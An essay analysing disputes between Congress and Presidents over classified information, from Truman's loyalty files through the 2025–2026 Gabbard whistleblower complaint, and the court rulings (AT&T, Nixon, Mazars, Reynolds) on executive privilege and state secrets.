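In early 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy was accusing State Department employees of disloyalty, and a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee under Millard Tydings investigated. On March 28 it subpoenaed the employees' loyalty files, which consisted mostly of FBI reports, from the heads of the State Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission. Truman had ordered in 1948 that all outside requests for such files go to him, and he directed all three not to comply.

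The Attorney General relied on the long history of Presidents protecting investigative files. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, argued that the reports contained unverified allegations and that sources would stop talking if Congress could read what they had said.

The refusal lasted about five weeks. It then became known that the State Department had already shown the same files to the House Appropriations Committee in 1947, before Truman's order. On May 4, Truman agreed to let the subcommittee see them, reasoning that showing Congress files it had already seen would not set a precedent.

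Truman required senators to read the files in a room at the White House. They could not take notes away or discuss individual cases by name anywhere else, and no FBI employee would help them interpret what they read. The subcommittee had won access to the complete files, but these conditions made them difficult to use, and Truman could say that he had kept the principle.

### The Pike Committee and Henry Kissinger

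Olson's 1982 history covers Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter but omits Gerald Ford, whose 1975 fight with the House is probably the most important modern precedent for a dispute over classified programs.

The House had created a select committee, chaired by Otis Pike of New York, to investigate the intelligence agencies. In September the committee published part of an intelligence assessment from the 1973 Middle East war, including four words that the CIA thought would reveal its eavesdropping on Egypt. The next day Ford cut off the committee's access to classified material and asked it to return what it had. Access resumed about three weeks later, after the committee agreed not to publish secrets over the President's objection unless a court allowed it.

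In November the committee issued several subpoenas. The hardest one to resolve was for the State Department's recommendations for covert operations since 1961. Ford formally asserted executive privilege and told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger not to comply. The administration mainly argued that the documents would expose advice to Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon, although it also mentioned sensitive military and diplomatic assessments. This emphasis on advice may be why Shaub could write that no President since Watergate had formally asserted privilege over national security information, except in diplomacy. But covert operations are a national security subject, so his statement needs at least a qualification.

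On November 14 the committee voted to hold Kissinger in contempt. The resolution went to the full House, which never voted on it. White House officials then briefed the committee's representatives on what the documents said, and on December 10 Pike announced that the committee had obtained substantial compliance. Ford kept the documents, but the committee had learned enough to drop the matter. The dispute over the subpoena lasted about five weeks.

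The contempt vote seems to have worked because the full House might well have voted against a sitting Secretary of State. But in January 1976 the House voted to keep the final report of Pike's committee secret unless the President approved its release, and most of what the public learned from the report came from a leak to the *Village Voice*. A separate dispute from the same period, over records of national security wiretaps, went to court as *United States v. AT&T*.

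### The CIA documents that nobody claimed

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began to study how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The CIA made more than six million pages available on computers in a building it controlled. Christopher Fox, the current inspector general for the intelligence agencies, wrote in *Statement for the Record* (2026) that the committee's staff found some techniques were "ineffective, abusive, and misrepresented to policymakers and Congress." He also recalled the allegation, substantiated by the CIA's own inspector general in 2014, that CIA personnel had improperly gone into the committee's computer systems.

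The committee never got roughly 9,400 other documents, which the CIA set aside because the White House might want to claim executive privilege over them. Barack Obama neither claimed it nor released the documents. The committee wrote to the White House about them three times in 2013 and received no answer. It published a summary of the study in December 2014 without having read the documents.

This is the clearest example of what Shaub called prophylactic privilege. Ford had to refuse in his own name and then face a contempt vote, but Obama never had to say what the documents were or why the Senate should not see them, so the committee had no decision to contest. It was also reluctant to force one, because Democrats controlled both the Senate and the White House and the committee already had millions of pages. Its leaders therefore had reasons to finish the study rather than start a constitutional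 fight.

Many of the 9,400 documents may have been ordinary White House deliberations, which a court might well have protected. The trouble with leaving the question open for five years is that nobody outside the executive branch can say whether they were.

### The Ukraine complaint and the "urgent concern" opinion

The next two disputes began with whistleblowers. Employees of the intelligence agencies who want to report a serious problem to Congress can file an "urgent concern" complaint with the intelligence community's inspector general, an internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies and has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.

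On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer filed a complaint about a phone call in which Donald Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and apparently credible and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on August 26. Maguire did not forward it but consulted the White House and OLC.

In an opinion dated September 3 and signed by its head, Steven Engel, OLC concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern." The statute covered problems with intelligence activities under the director's authority. Engel reasoned that a President's phone call with a foreign leader was diplomacy, and that the President was not a member of the intelligence community whose conduct the inspector general supervised. He concluded that Maguire therefore had no duty to send the complaint to Congress, and that the Justice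 Department could look into any possible crime.

The opinion was a respectable reading of the statute's words, but it had an obvious practical defect, because it let lawyers who worked for the President overrule the inspector general about a complaint against the President. About 70 inspectors general from across the government protested that the opinion would discourage whistleblowers.

Atkinson told the committees on September 9 that a complaint existed, but did not describe it. Four days later Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, subpoenaed Maguire. Maguire's office replied that the complaint involved potentially privileged communications, but Trump never asserted privilege. On September 24 the Republican-controlled Senate voted unanimously for the complaint's release, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry. The committees received the complaint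 the next day, 44 days after the officer filed it, and a lightly redacted version became public on September 26.

Berman counts this among the times when Trump "bowed to pressure to disclose." OLC had not changed its opinion, but relying on it had become politically harder. The Senate vote probably mattered a good deal, since it showed Trump that his own party would not defend the secrecy.

The executive branch later released more about the case on its own initiative, when Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard declassified records from Atkinson's investigation on April 13, 2026 (Rodriguez, *Gabbard Exposes Congressional Plot to Impeach Trump*, 2026). Her office argued in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (ODNI, 2026) that Atkinson had relied on politicized, second-hand evidence. Congress had also kept parts of the case secret. The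 House Intelligence Committee had held the transcripts of Atkinson's closed testimony since the impeachment and voted to release them only in March 2026, under a Republican chair.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

After 2019, Congress amended the law to give the inspector general "sole authority" to decide what is an urgent concern, which closed the gap OLC had used. The next major dispute was over the security instructions a whistleblower needs before talking to Congress.

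Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the complainant's lawyers to Gabbard's general counsel, gives the most detailed chronology and quotes both the general counsel's arguments and Fox's report to Congress. An intelligence employee filed a one-page complaint in mid-April 2025 and completed it with classified evidence on May 21. The complaint alleged that, for political purposes, officials had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department.

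On June 4, the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. On June 9, after seeing new evidence, she found that the allegation about the report did not appear credible. She still could not assess the other allegation. The complainant's lawyers said they learned of the June 9 finding only in February 2026.

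A whistleblower whose complaint does not appear credible can still take it to the intelligence committees, but must first get directions from the Director of National Intelligence on how to do so securely. In the case of a complaint against Director Tulsi Gabbard, the whistleblower asked for directions on June 6. The inspector general's office then asked Gabbard's office about them at least once a month, and the whistleblower's lawyers asked again in November, but no directions came. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* reports that on January 30, 2026, Gabbard approved delivery of the complaint to Congress.

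On February 2 Fox, who had succeeded Johnson, had copies of the complaint delivered by hand to the Gang of Eight, with large parts blacked out. Members had to return the complaint after reading it and could not take notes, much like the senators of 1950. By then more than eight months had passed since the complainant finished filing. Democrats have said more than nine, which is right only if one counts from April, when the complainant filed the first page.

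Gabbard's office told Klepper (2026), in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*, that the complaint contained so much classified detail that it needed a long legal and security review. Gabbard also said that her acting general counsel had never told her she owed the complainant any instructions. In Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she dismissed the accusation that she had withheld it as "lies and baseless accusations." Fox's account gives the security argument some support. He wrote that the underlying intelligence was the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern complaint, and that the agency that produced it would normally share it with the Gang of Eight only orally.

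Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, appears to have been mistaken when he said that the complaint should by law have reached Congress within 21 days. A flowchart in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) shows that the seven-day forwarding deadline applies only to complaints that appear credible, and Johnson never found that this one did. For other complaints, the statute requires the director to give security directions but sets no date. Gabbard's general counsel made this point, and the complainant's lawyers conceded that he "might be technically correct," but argued that Congress cannot have meant the director to take forever. Their reading is more sensible, but a director can much more easily miss a deadline that a court has to infer than one written in the statute.

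Members of the Gang of Eight then asked to see the intelligence report behind the complaint. On February 13, Gabbard's office emailed Democratic staff that it could not send an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege to portions" of the information, according to The New Republic, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The intelligence reportedly concerned an intercepted conversation in which two foreigners discussed Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law.

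Senator Mark Warner and Jim Himes, his counterpart in the House, replied on February 24 in a letter that Warner's office included in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). They asked whether the President had asserted privilege and, if not, who had. They called a privilege claim over this kind of report unprecedented and doubted that privilege could apply. Executive privilege typically protects the deliberations of the President and his senior advisers, they wrote, and Kushner was not a senior official. That is a strong objection to a presidential communications claim but a weaker one to the national security component, which does not depend on who is talking.

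There seems to have been no public reply, so it is unclear whether this was a formal assertion of privilege. Under Reagan's 1982 memorandum, nobody had the authority to make the claim unless Trump made the decision himself. If he did, it would be a rare modern case of a President formally claiming privilege over intelligence. Gabbard can no longer answer as director, since Trump had named Bill Pulte acting director by June 9, as Techdirt noted.

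Warner and Himes could only ask, because Republicans chaired both committees. Klepper reported that the chairs, Tom Cotton in the Senate and Rick Crawford in the House, had already rejected the complaint. Cotton agreed with the finding that it did not appear credible and thought opposition to Trump's policies had prompted it. The complainant's lawyer replied that nobody could fairly reach that conclusion from such a heavily redacted text.

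The whistleblower channel has trouble even when no President is involved. Fox told the House Intelligence Committee in June 2026 that his office had received 52 urgent concern complaints in five fiscal years and had found "systemic delays" in its handling of them. He described agencies that "delay, deter, deny." In one case, he asked another agency's inspector general for any reviews of a matter and was told there were no responsive documents, although that office had begun a review eight days earlier. Fox had a reason to stress the obstruction because he was asking Congress for more investigators and power, but he was also criticizing agencies of the administration he serves in. The Intelligence Community Inspector General received seven such complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and sent none to Congress.

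### What made Presidents yield

| Dispute | Who demanded what | Ground for withholding | Formal assertion by the President? | What Congress received | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Clair, 1792 | House committee: papers on a failed military campaign | Possible harm to the public, raised but not used | No | The papers | Days to weeks |
| Jay Treaty, 1796 | House: negotiating instructions and correspondence | Diplomatic secrecy; no House role in treaties | Yes, in substance | House: nothing. The Senate already had the papers | Refused within a week |
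| Loyalty files, 1950 | Senate subcommittee: State Department personnel files | Confidential FBI sources and methods | Yes, in substance | Supervised reading at the White House | About 5 weeks |
| Pike Committee, 1975 | House committee: covert action recommendations | Advice to Presidents; military and diplomatic secrets | Yes | A briefing on the contents | About 5 weeks |
| CIA interrogation study, 2009–2014 | Senate committee: CIA records | Privilege that the White House might claim later | No | Over 6 million pages, without about 9,400 documents | Never delivered during the study |
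| Ukraine complaint, 2019 | House committee: whistleblower complaint | Not an "urgent concern"; potentially privileged | No | The complaint | 44 days |
| Gabbard complaint, 2025–2026 | Whistleblower and Gang of Eight: complaint and intelligence report | Security review; then executive privilege | Unclear | A heavily redacted complaint, without the unredacted report | Over 8 months for the complaint |

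Presidents openly refused in three of the seven disputes. Washington gave up nothing after refusing in 1796, but Truman and Ford both let Congress learn the contents within about five weeks. The least successful modern demand was for the CIA documents, over which no President asserted privilege. A formal assertion is therefore not obviously the executive branch's strongest move, because unlike delay, it gives Congress a decision to attack and a person to blame.

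In 1950, 1975 and 2026, members got partial access, which let them read or hear secrets but not take them away. This can be a fair compromise when the worry is a leak. But a member then has to remember what a document said, cannot show it to an expert, and may be unable to prove later that an official's public testimony contradicted it.

Presidents gave way for different reasons. Truman's claim failed when it emerged that Congress had already seen the files. In other cases, the need for secrecy ended. In 1981, Reagan ordered Interior Secretary James Watt to withhold 31 documents about Canadian investment in US mineral leases, and a House committee voted 23 to 19 to hold Watt in contempt. By then Watt had made his decision about Canada, and he told the subcommittee he hoped more documents could be released now that the deliberations were over.

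Ford and Trump each yielded under the threat of action by a whole chamber. Pike's committee had a contempt resolution ready for the House floor, and in 2019 Trump faced an impeachment inquiry and a unanimous Senate. No court ordered either concession, and a lawsuit would have taken far longer. The House spent about two years in litigation trying to get testimony from Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn. Congress can also threaten to withhold money, as it did in 2025 when it demanded the Pentagon's videos of strikes on boats.

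No such threat backed the demands in the Senate's interrogation study or the Gabbard complaint. During the interrogation study, the President's party controlled the Senate, and those who could have escalated already had enough material. When the Gabbard complaint arose, the President's party controlled both chambers, and those who could have escalated did not think the complaint deserved it. From January 2027, the Democrats who were asking about the Gabbard report will be able to subpoena it.

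## What have courts decided about secrets under congressional subpoena?

Courts have refused to give either branch final authority over national security secrets, but they have not said when a President must hand one over to Congress. The case that came closest is *United States v. AT&T*, which the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) heard in 1976 and again in 1977. The other leading cases concerned a President's conversations, his private finances and a former President's records, so they apply to a weapons program only by analogy.

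### The FBI's letters to the telephone company

In 1976 a House subcommittee chaired by John Moss was investigating warrantless wiretaps that the FBI had placed on national security grounds. It suspected abuse and wanted to know whether Congress should restrict the practice. For each tap, the FBI asked AT&T to lease it a line to carry the intercepted calls to a monitoring station, and from 1969 it made these requests in writing. On June 22 the subcommittee subpoenaed the letters. *Assertion of Executive Privilege by You and Authorization to Bring Action*, which President Gerald Ford's counsel, Philip Buchen (1976), sent him, included an affidavit in which the FBI counted 748 requests since the start of 1966, including 141 in 1975.

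Each letter gave little more than the number or address of the line to tap. But a foreign government could have used a full set to work out which of its agents the FBI knew about and which it had missed.

The Justice Department instead offered the subcommittee the memoranda that had persuaded the Attorney General to approve each tap. Congress would have learned more from these than from the letters, because they explained the purpose of the surveillance. By July 20 the two sides had a draft agreement covering two sample years, 1972 and 1975. The subcommittee would get almost complete memoranda on domestic taps. For a sample of the foreign intelligence taps, its staff would read edited copies at the FBI, with a general description such as "Middle Eastern diplomat" in place of each name. The department would also hand over the unedited memoranda on any taps of candidates or elected officials.

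The deal failed over how to check the editing. The subcommittee wanted three staff members with security clearances to compare some of the edited copies with the originals and bring back notes. Buchen warned Ford that this would expose sources and methods to the entire House, because its rules gave all members access to committee files. Moss replied that few members used this right, and that members had long had access to secrets about nuclear weapons and spy satellites. The White House offered to let Moss inspect the originals himself, but the subcommittee refused. In Ford's final offer, the Attorney General would review any disputed description, with an appeal to the President. Moss rejected it the same day because the executive branch would still be checking its own work.

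Attorney General Edward Levi recommended that Ford "assert Executive Privilege as to these records," and on July 22 Ford told AT&T to refuse the subpoena "as an agent of the United States." This looks like a formal assertion over intelligence secrets, and so another exception to Jonathan Shaub's statement that there had been none since Watergate outside diplomacy. The Congressional Research Service also leaves it off its list of assertions, perhaps because the documents were in a company's files.

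AT&T still intended to comply the next day, so the Justice Department sued to stop it. Judge Oliver Gasch granted a permanent injunction on July 30. He said he was balancing the two branches' interests, but he accepted the President's judgment of the danger without assessing it himself. (Gasch also made the 1988 ruling on nondisclosure agreements that the Supreme Court vacated.)

### The first appeal: an order to negotiate

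Moss appealed on behalf of the House. In *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company et al.* (1976), Judge Harold Leventhal wrote for a three-judge panel that the court faced "patently conflicting assertions of absolute authority."

The House relied on the Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution, which protects members of Congress from prosecution or suit over their legislative acts. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court had held that the clause prevented a private organization from blocking a Senate subpoena for the organization's bank records. The House argued that the executive branch could not block a subpoena either. The Justice Department argued that once a court found some risk to national security, it had to let the President decide whether the risk was acceptable.

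The court pointed out problems with both claims but did not rule on either. *Eastland* might not apply when the objection came from another branch with its own constitutional powers. *Curtiss-Wright* did not require judges to defer to the President when the result would "impede Congress in exercising its legislative powers," because the President in that case had been using authority that Congress gave him. The court also distinguished *United States v. Reynolds*, the main case on the state secrets privilege, because it involved private plaintiffs with a doubtful need for the evidence.

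Staying out of the dispute would have favored the subcommittee, because AT&T would have handed over the letters without an injunction to stop it. But the judges did not want to weigh the two interests. They would have had to estimate how likely the subcommittee was to leak and how much damage a leak would do, which Leventhal called a "delicate and possibly unseemly determination." He also saw a serious problem with letting the President win outright. If a President could block such a subpoena, Congress might be unable to make sure that it was not paying for illegal wiretaps on Americans.

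The court told the parties to negotiate and asked Gasch to report within three months. It suggested that they build on the July draft and have a judge privately compare the edited and original memoranda if they disagreed about a description. The court left the injunction in place for the foreign intelligence letters but ordered Gasch to lift it for the domestic ones, because the executive branch had never argued that giving those to the subcommittee would endanger national security.

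The full House had voted in August 1976 to authorize Moss to take part in the lawsuit. In a footnote to the opinion, Leventhal wrote that a subpoena is "clearly stronger" against a national security objection when the whole chamber has backed it. Such a vote helps answer the objection that a committee speaks only for itself, but it is not the same as a law, because one party can still supply it.

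### The second appeal: a procedure for checking the secrets

Talks resumed in March 1977, after Jimmy Carter became President. His Justice Department first offered only edited memoranda, with the Attorney General checking any that the subcommittee questioned. Three days later it proposed that a judge check them instead. The subcommittee refused, arguing that a judge would not know what mattered to its investigation. In May, after prompting from the appeals court, the department agreed for the first time to show the staff some originals. It offered 10 of the 217 foreign intelligence memoranda from the two sample years and reserved the right to replace the most sensitive ones with others. The subcommittee wanted at least a quarter of the 217, or about 54.

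Leventhal (1977) found that the talks had "narrowed but not bridged the gap," and this time the court ruled on the claims of absolute authority. It first held that the dispute was not a "political question," an issue that judges leave to the elected branches. Neither side had a clear constitutional right to decide the matter alone, and a court might be able to produce a workable settlement.

The court said the executive branch's claim to absolute discretion over national security "does not stand up" because the Constitution divides power in that area between the President and Congress. For example, a President needs the Senate's consent to make a treaty.

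The court rejected the House's claim because witnesses prosecuted for defying Congress can challenge the demand in their defense, and judges can rule on those challenges without violating the Speech or Debate Clause. AT&T could have obtained a ruling this way by refusing to comply. The court thought it would be strange if the Constitution allowed judicial review for someone who defied Congress but not for a company that sought a ruling before deciding whether to comply.

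The court then set out a procedure:

1. The subcommittee's staff would choose 10 of the original memoranda at random and compare them with the edited versions.
2. The staff could report orally to the subcommittee, while the Justice Department kept the documents.
3. If the Attorney General wanted to substitute another memorandum for one the staff had chosen, he would first have to satisfy the district judge, in private, that the edited version was accurate and fair and that the original was extraordinarily sensitive.
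4. The injunction would remain until the parties had tried this procedure and found it inadequate.

The sample was the size the Justice Department had offered, but the Attorney General could no longer remove a document from it on his own authority. The court also warned that it would reassess what the subcommittee needed if the comparison revealed "cheating or deceptiveness." This gave the department a strong reason to edit honestly, even though the staff would see fewer than 5 percent of the originals.

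In its first ruling, the court refused to resolve the dispute because the branches had not yet made the effort at compromise that the Constitution requires. By the second ruling, in 1977, the parties had been negotiating for months, and the court decided how many documents the staff would see and when a judge would step in. The Congressional Research Service's statement that the court refused to resolve the dispute is therefore a fair description of only the first ruling. The 1977 ruling also described an "implicit constitutional mandate to seek optimal accommodation," which lawyers for both branches have quoted ever since, usually to accuse the other side of failing to bargain.

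Fisher reports that the parties eventually settled and that the court dismissed the case on December 21, 1978, but does not give the terms of the settlement. The compromise that the Congressional Research Service describes is the procedure in the 1977 opinion, so the final arrangement may have been different. The dismissal came two and a half years after the subpoena. The term of the House that issued the subpoena had ended in January 1977, the same month Ford left office.

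As Fisher notes, the administration in this case had to give up its claim to decide alone what Congress could see. But the court never ordered anyone to give the subcommittee a foreign intelligence letter, and the executive branch kept control of the originals.

### The standards from the Watergate tapes

The standards that lawyers quote most often come from two 1974 cases about Richard Nixon's White House recordings. Neither involved military secrets.

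In *Senate Select Committee v. Nixon*, the Senate's Watergate committee sued for five tapes. The D.C. Circuit treated a President's conversations as presumptively privileged and required the committee to show that the tapes were "demonstrably critical" to its work. The committee failed, largely because the House Judiciary Committee had begun impeachment proceedings and already had the tapes, which made the Senate committee's need "merely cumulative" in the court's view. Nixon had also published transcripts, and the court could not identify any legislative decision that depended on hearing the recordings.

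The Congressional Research Service argues that William Barr and other executive branch lawyers misread this decision when they treated oversight as a generally weaker ground for a demand than lawmaking. It points to the court's emphasis on the "peculiar circumstances" of the case. The Watergate committee also, unusually, had no authority to propose legislation of its own. In 1977, the Supreme Court upheld a law that put Nixon's papers in government custody, partly because Congress might need them to judge whether new laws were necessary. The Research Service's narrower reading is more persuasive. Even so, the "demonstrably critical" standard remains a precedent of the court that hears most of these disputes, and a committee that ignores it is taking a risk.

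Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Nixon* that a criminal trial's specific need for tapes outweighed the President's privilege, but it limited its reasoning to cases with no claimed need to protect "military, diplomatic, or sensitive national security secrets."

The executive branch can fairly cite this phrase as a sign that the Court would protect such secrets more strongly than ordinary presidential conversations. The Court did not say how much more strongly, or against whom. Fisher calls the passage "clumsy dicta," meaning remarks that were not needed for the decision and so do not bind later courts. He argues that it has no bearing on Congress because Congress, unlike the courts, has its own constitutional powers over military affairs. This may be too dismissive, since Leventhal cited the same passage in the first AT&T appeal as a reason to doubt that Congress's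 immunity from suit was absolute when the President was protecting secrets.

### *Mazars* and *Thompson*

*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) was the first Supreme Court decision on a congressional subpoena for a President's information, but it was not about executive privilege. Three House committees had subpoenaed Donald Trump's financial records from his banks and his accounting firm, and he sued as a private citizen. Trump wanted the Court to apply the demanding standards from the Nixon cases. The House thought that a valid legislative purpose should be enough. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for seven justices, rejected both positions and told the lower courts to consider at least four things:

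1. Whether the legislative purpose justifies involving the President, which it does not if Congress could reasonably get the information elsewhere.
2. Whether the subpoena is "no broader than reasonably necessary" for that purpose.
3. How much evidence Congress has offered that the information would help it consider possible legislation.
4. How much of a burden the subpoena puts on the President, given that it comes from a political rival.

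Roberts said other considerations might matter too. The case went back to the lower courts, and in 2022 the D.C. Circuit upheld a narrower version of one committee's subpoena. The parties settled that year, more than three years after the committee first issued the subpoena.

*Trump v. Thompson* arose from a request rather than a subpoena. In 2021, the House committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol asked the National Archives for records from Trump's White House, under a statute that gives Congress access to a former President's papers. President Joe Biden declined to claim privilege over the first batches, but Trump claimed it and sued. The D.C. Circuit ruled against him that December.

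In January 2022 the Supreme Court refused to block the release. The appeals court had concluded that Trump would have lost even if he had still been President, so the justices did not decide how much power a former President has to overrule his successor. They said the appeals court's discussion of that question was not binding. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that a former President must be able to claim the privilege, but that the standards from both Nixon cases may apply to his claim. The sitting President had agreed to disclosure, so Congress may get records of an old secret program much more easily after an election brings in a new President.

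### One request under each standard

Suppose the Pentagon has a secret missile, and the House Armed Services Committee is considering a bill to stop buying the missile unless it hits its target in at least eight of ten flights. The committee subpoenas the results of the twelve flights so far. The President asserts executive privilege, arguing that the results would show an enemy how to defeat the missile. He offers a two-page summary instead.

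*United States v. Nixon* provides the least help. Engineers recorded the results, and the D.C. Circuit has held that the presidential communications privilege does not cover internal agency documents that never reached the White House. The Congressional Research Service notes that those rulings came from a grand jury investigation and a public records case, and that in the first the court took no position on congressional demands. The President would therefore rely on the national security component of executive privilege. *Nixon* reserves that issue without setting a standard, so both sides would quote it and a judge would have to find a standard elsewhere.

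The committee would have a fairly strong case under *Senate Select Committee*. Its bill's main condition is the missile's hit rate, so it can name the decision it cannot responsibly make without the results. The President would answer that the summary is enough or, if another committee has already seen the data, that the request is cumulative.

The first three *Mazars* considerations also favor the committee, since nobody outside the program has the results, the subpoena covers only twelve flights, and the text of the bill shows why the results matter. The fourth is harder to apply, because Roberts was concerned about distraction and harassment of a President over his personal papers, and copying twelve reports would cause little distraction. The main objection is the risk of a leak, which did not arise in *Mazars* in the same way. A judge could also consider that risk, but would have no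 guidance on how much weight to give it.

Under the AT&T approach, the judge would probably send the parties to negotiate before deciding who is right. If they failed to agree, staff with security clearances might compare the summary with the full reports of two or three flights chosen at random. The committee would have a good argument for this check, because the first AT&T opinion suggested that independent verification could be "critical to the performance of its legislative function."

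Without the bill, the standards differ more. If the committee only wants to know whether the program is well run, the executive branch would argue that the committee's demand fails under *Senate Select Committee*. The demand might still pass under *Mazars* if the committee could explain what legislation the results might lead to. The subcommittee in *AT&T* had no particular bill either. It was investigating whether one was needed, and the court accepted this, noting that everyone conceded the subject was suitable for legislation.

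The missile case also shows a limit of the AT&T procedure. Moss's subcommittee could judge whether the FBI was abusing its power without knowing the names of foreign targets, so editing could protect the secret and leave most of what Congress needed. But the missile's hit rate is both the secret and the fact Congress needs, so editing cannot separate them. A court could at most control who sees the number and where. If the President would not accept even that, the judge would have to decide whose need was greater, which the AT&T court avoided.

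### What the cases leave open

None of these courts decided how great a need Congress must show to overcome the national security component of executive privilege. The D.C. Circuit rejected the President's claim to absolute discretion but did not hold that any particular secret had to be disclosed. Its rulings bind the federal trial judges in Washington, where most such cases begin, but not the Supreme Court, which could base a much stronger privilege on the reserved passage in *Nixon*.

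It is also unclear how far a judge may question a President's prediction of harm. Gasch accepted Ford's prediction. The appeals court disapproved of that much deference and had a judge check whether the editing was honest, but it never decided what a judge should do if he thought the President had described a secret honestly while exaggerating its danger. That question may matter more in practice than the formal standard, because an official can nearly always describe some way a technical detail might help an enemy.

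AT&T was also unusual because the company holding the documents was willing to give them up, which forced the executive branch to sue before the deadline. When an agency holds the documents, it can keep them, and the delay hurts Congress instead. The Justice Department did sue first in one such dispute, after the House voted in 1982 to hold the head of the Environmental Protection Agency in contempt. A district judge dismissed the suit in 1983, saying that courts should wait until "all possibilities for settlement have been exhausted," and the branches then reached an agreement. In later cases against White House and Justice Department officials, courts considered whether a committee can bring such a suit itself.

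## Can the state secrets privilege be used against Congress?

The state secrets privilege is a rule of evidence for lawsuits, so it gives an official no legal ground for refusing a committee's subpoena. The executive branch has to rely instead on the national security component of executive privilege. If Congress sues for the documents, government lawyers could try to invoke the state secrets privilege in court. No court appears to have decided whether that would work, and the answer depends a good deal on why the Supreme Court accepted the privilege in United States v. Reynolds (1953), a case about a military plane crash.

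### The widows' lawsuit

On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber crashed after an engine caught fire over Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. Three were civilian engineers on board for a test of secret electronic equipment. Their widows sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

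Secretary of the Air Force Thomas Finletter responded by formally claiming privilege. The Air Force's top lawyer swore that it could not release the material "without seriously hampering national security," but offered to let the widows question the survivors about anything unclassified. The trial judge wanted to read the documents himself before accepting the claim. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court upheld the judgment.

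The widows lost at the Supreme Court in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for six of the nine justices, set out a procedure that courts still follow. Only the government can claim the privilege, and the head of the department that controls the information must do so formally, after personally considering the matter. A judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret. The judge should examine the claim more closely when the other side has a greater need for the evidence. But he should not insist on reading the documents, even in private, if the circumstances alone convince him of the danger. Once he is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, "even the most compelling necessity" cannot overcome the privilege.

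Vinson thought that a report on this flight might well mention the secret equipment. He also doubted that the widows needed the report, because they had not accepted the offer to question the survivors. The justices ruled without reading the report.

The government had asked for much more, arguing mainly that department heads could withhold any document from the courts if they thought secrecy was in the public interest. Vinson declined to rule on that argument because of its "constitutional overtones." He reasoned instead that Congress had agreed to let people sue the government under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which make parties hand over only material that is "not privileged." *Reynolds* therefore interprets conditions that Congress set for private lawsuits, which makes it an odd basis for refusing Congress's demands for information.

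### What the accident report contained

The widows settled for $170,000. In February 2000 Judith Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, found the declassified accident report through an internet search. The report gave no details of the secret equipment. But it contained evidence of negligence, because the plane had lacked standard safeguards against engine overheating, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *State Secrets Protection Act* (2008). The encyclopedia article *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B-29 crash* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the bomber was "not considered safe for flight."

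The families went back to court, alleging that the government had defrauded the Supreme Court. In *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, Fisher (2008) took their side. He pointed out that newspapers had reported the secret equipment the day after the crash. The government's original brief had claimed the privilege only "to the extent that the report reveals military secrets," and Fisher wrote that "the extent was zero."

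Judge Ruggero Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, rejected the fraud claim for a unanimous appeals court. Finletter had warned against disclosing the airplane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance." Aldisert read "its" as referring to the bomber, as the widows' own lawyers had done in the 1950s. On that reading Finletter had claimed secrecy for the workings of the B-29, which the report did discuss, so his statement could have been true. Aldisert did not have to decide whether the report revealed anything sensitive about the mission. He noted that it named the squadron and mentioned that the project needed a plane able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet. (Fisher replied that this is what bombers do.)

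In the Department of Justice's *Herring v. United States*, government lawyers added that officials were unlikely to have lied to win a new privilege, because military secrets took up only a few pages of the original brief. The Supreme Court declined to hear the families' appeal in 2006.

Finletter's claim may well have been honest. The B-29 was still in service, and a trial judge in the later case thought that details of its engine problems could have helped an enemy. But even an honest claim didn't justify withholding the whole report, because a judge who read it could probably have blacked out a few lines and given the widows the rest. A committee faces the same difficulty when it has to rely on an agency's description of a document that nobody outside the executive branch has read.

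### When secrecy ends the whole case

Under *Reynolds*, a judge excludes privileged evidence from a lawsuit, but an older rule requires judges to dismiss some lawsuits entirely. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of a Civil War spy sued for wages that Abraham Lincoln had allegedly promised him. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because a trial would inevitably have exposed a secret that both sides had agreed to keep. The Court applied the same rule to alleged Cold War spies in 2005.

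The Court extended *Totten* to military technology in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a failed contract for a Navy stealth aircraft. The government said the contractors had defaulted, and the contractors could not present their plausible defense without revealing stealth secrets. The justices helped neither side and left them "where they stood when they knocked on the courthouse door," reasoning that both must have accepted this risk when they signed a secret contract. A government and a company in a dispute over a secret AI system could expect similar treatment, but Congress does not accept that risk by signing a contract.

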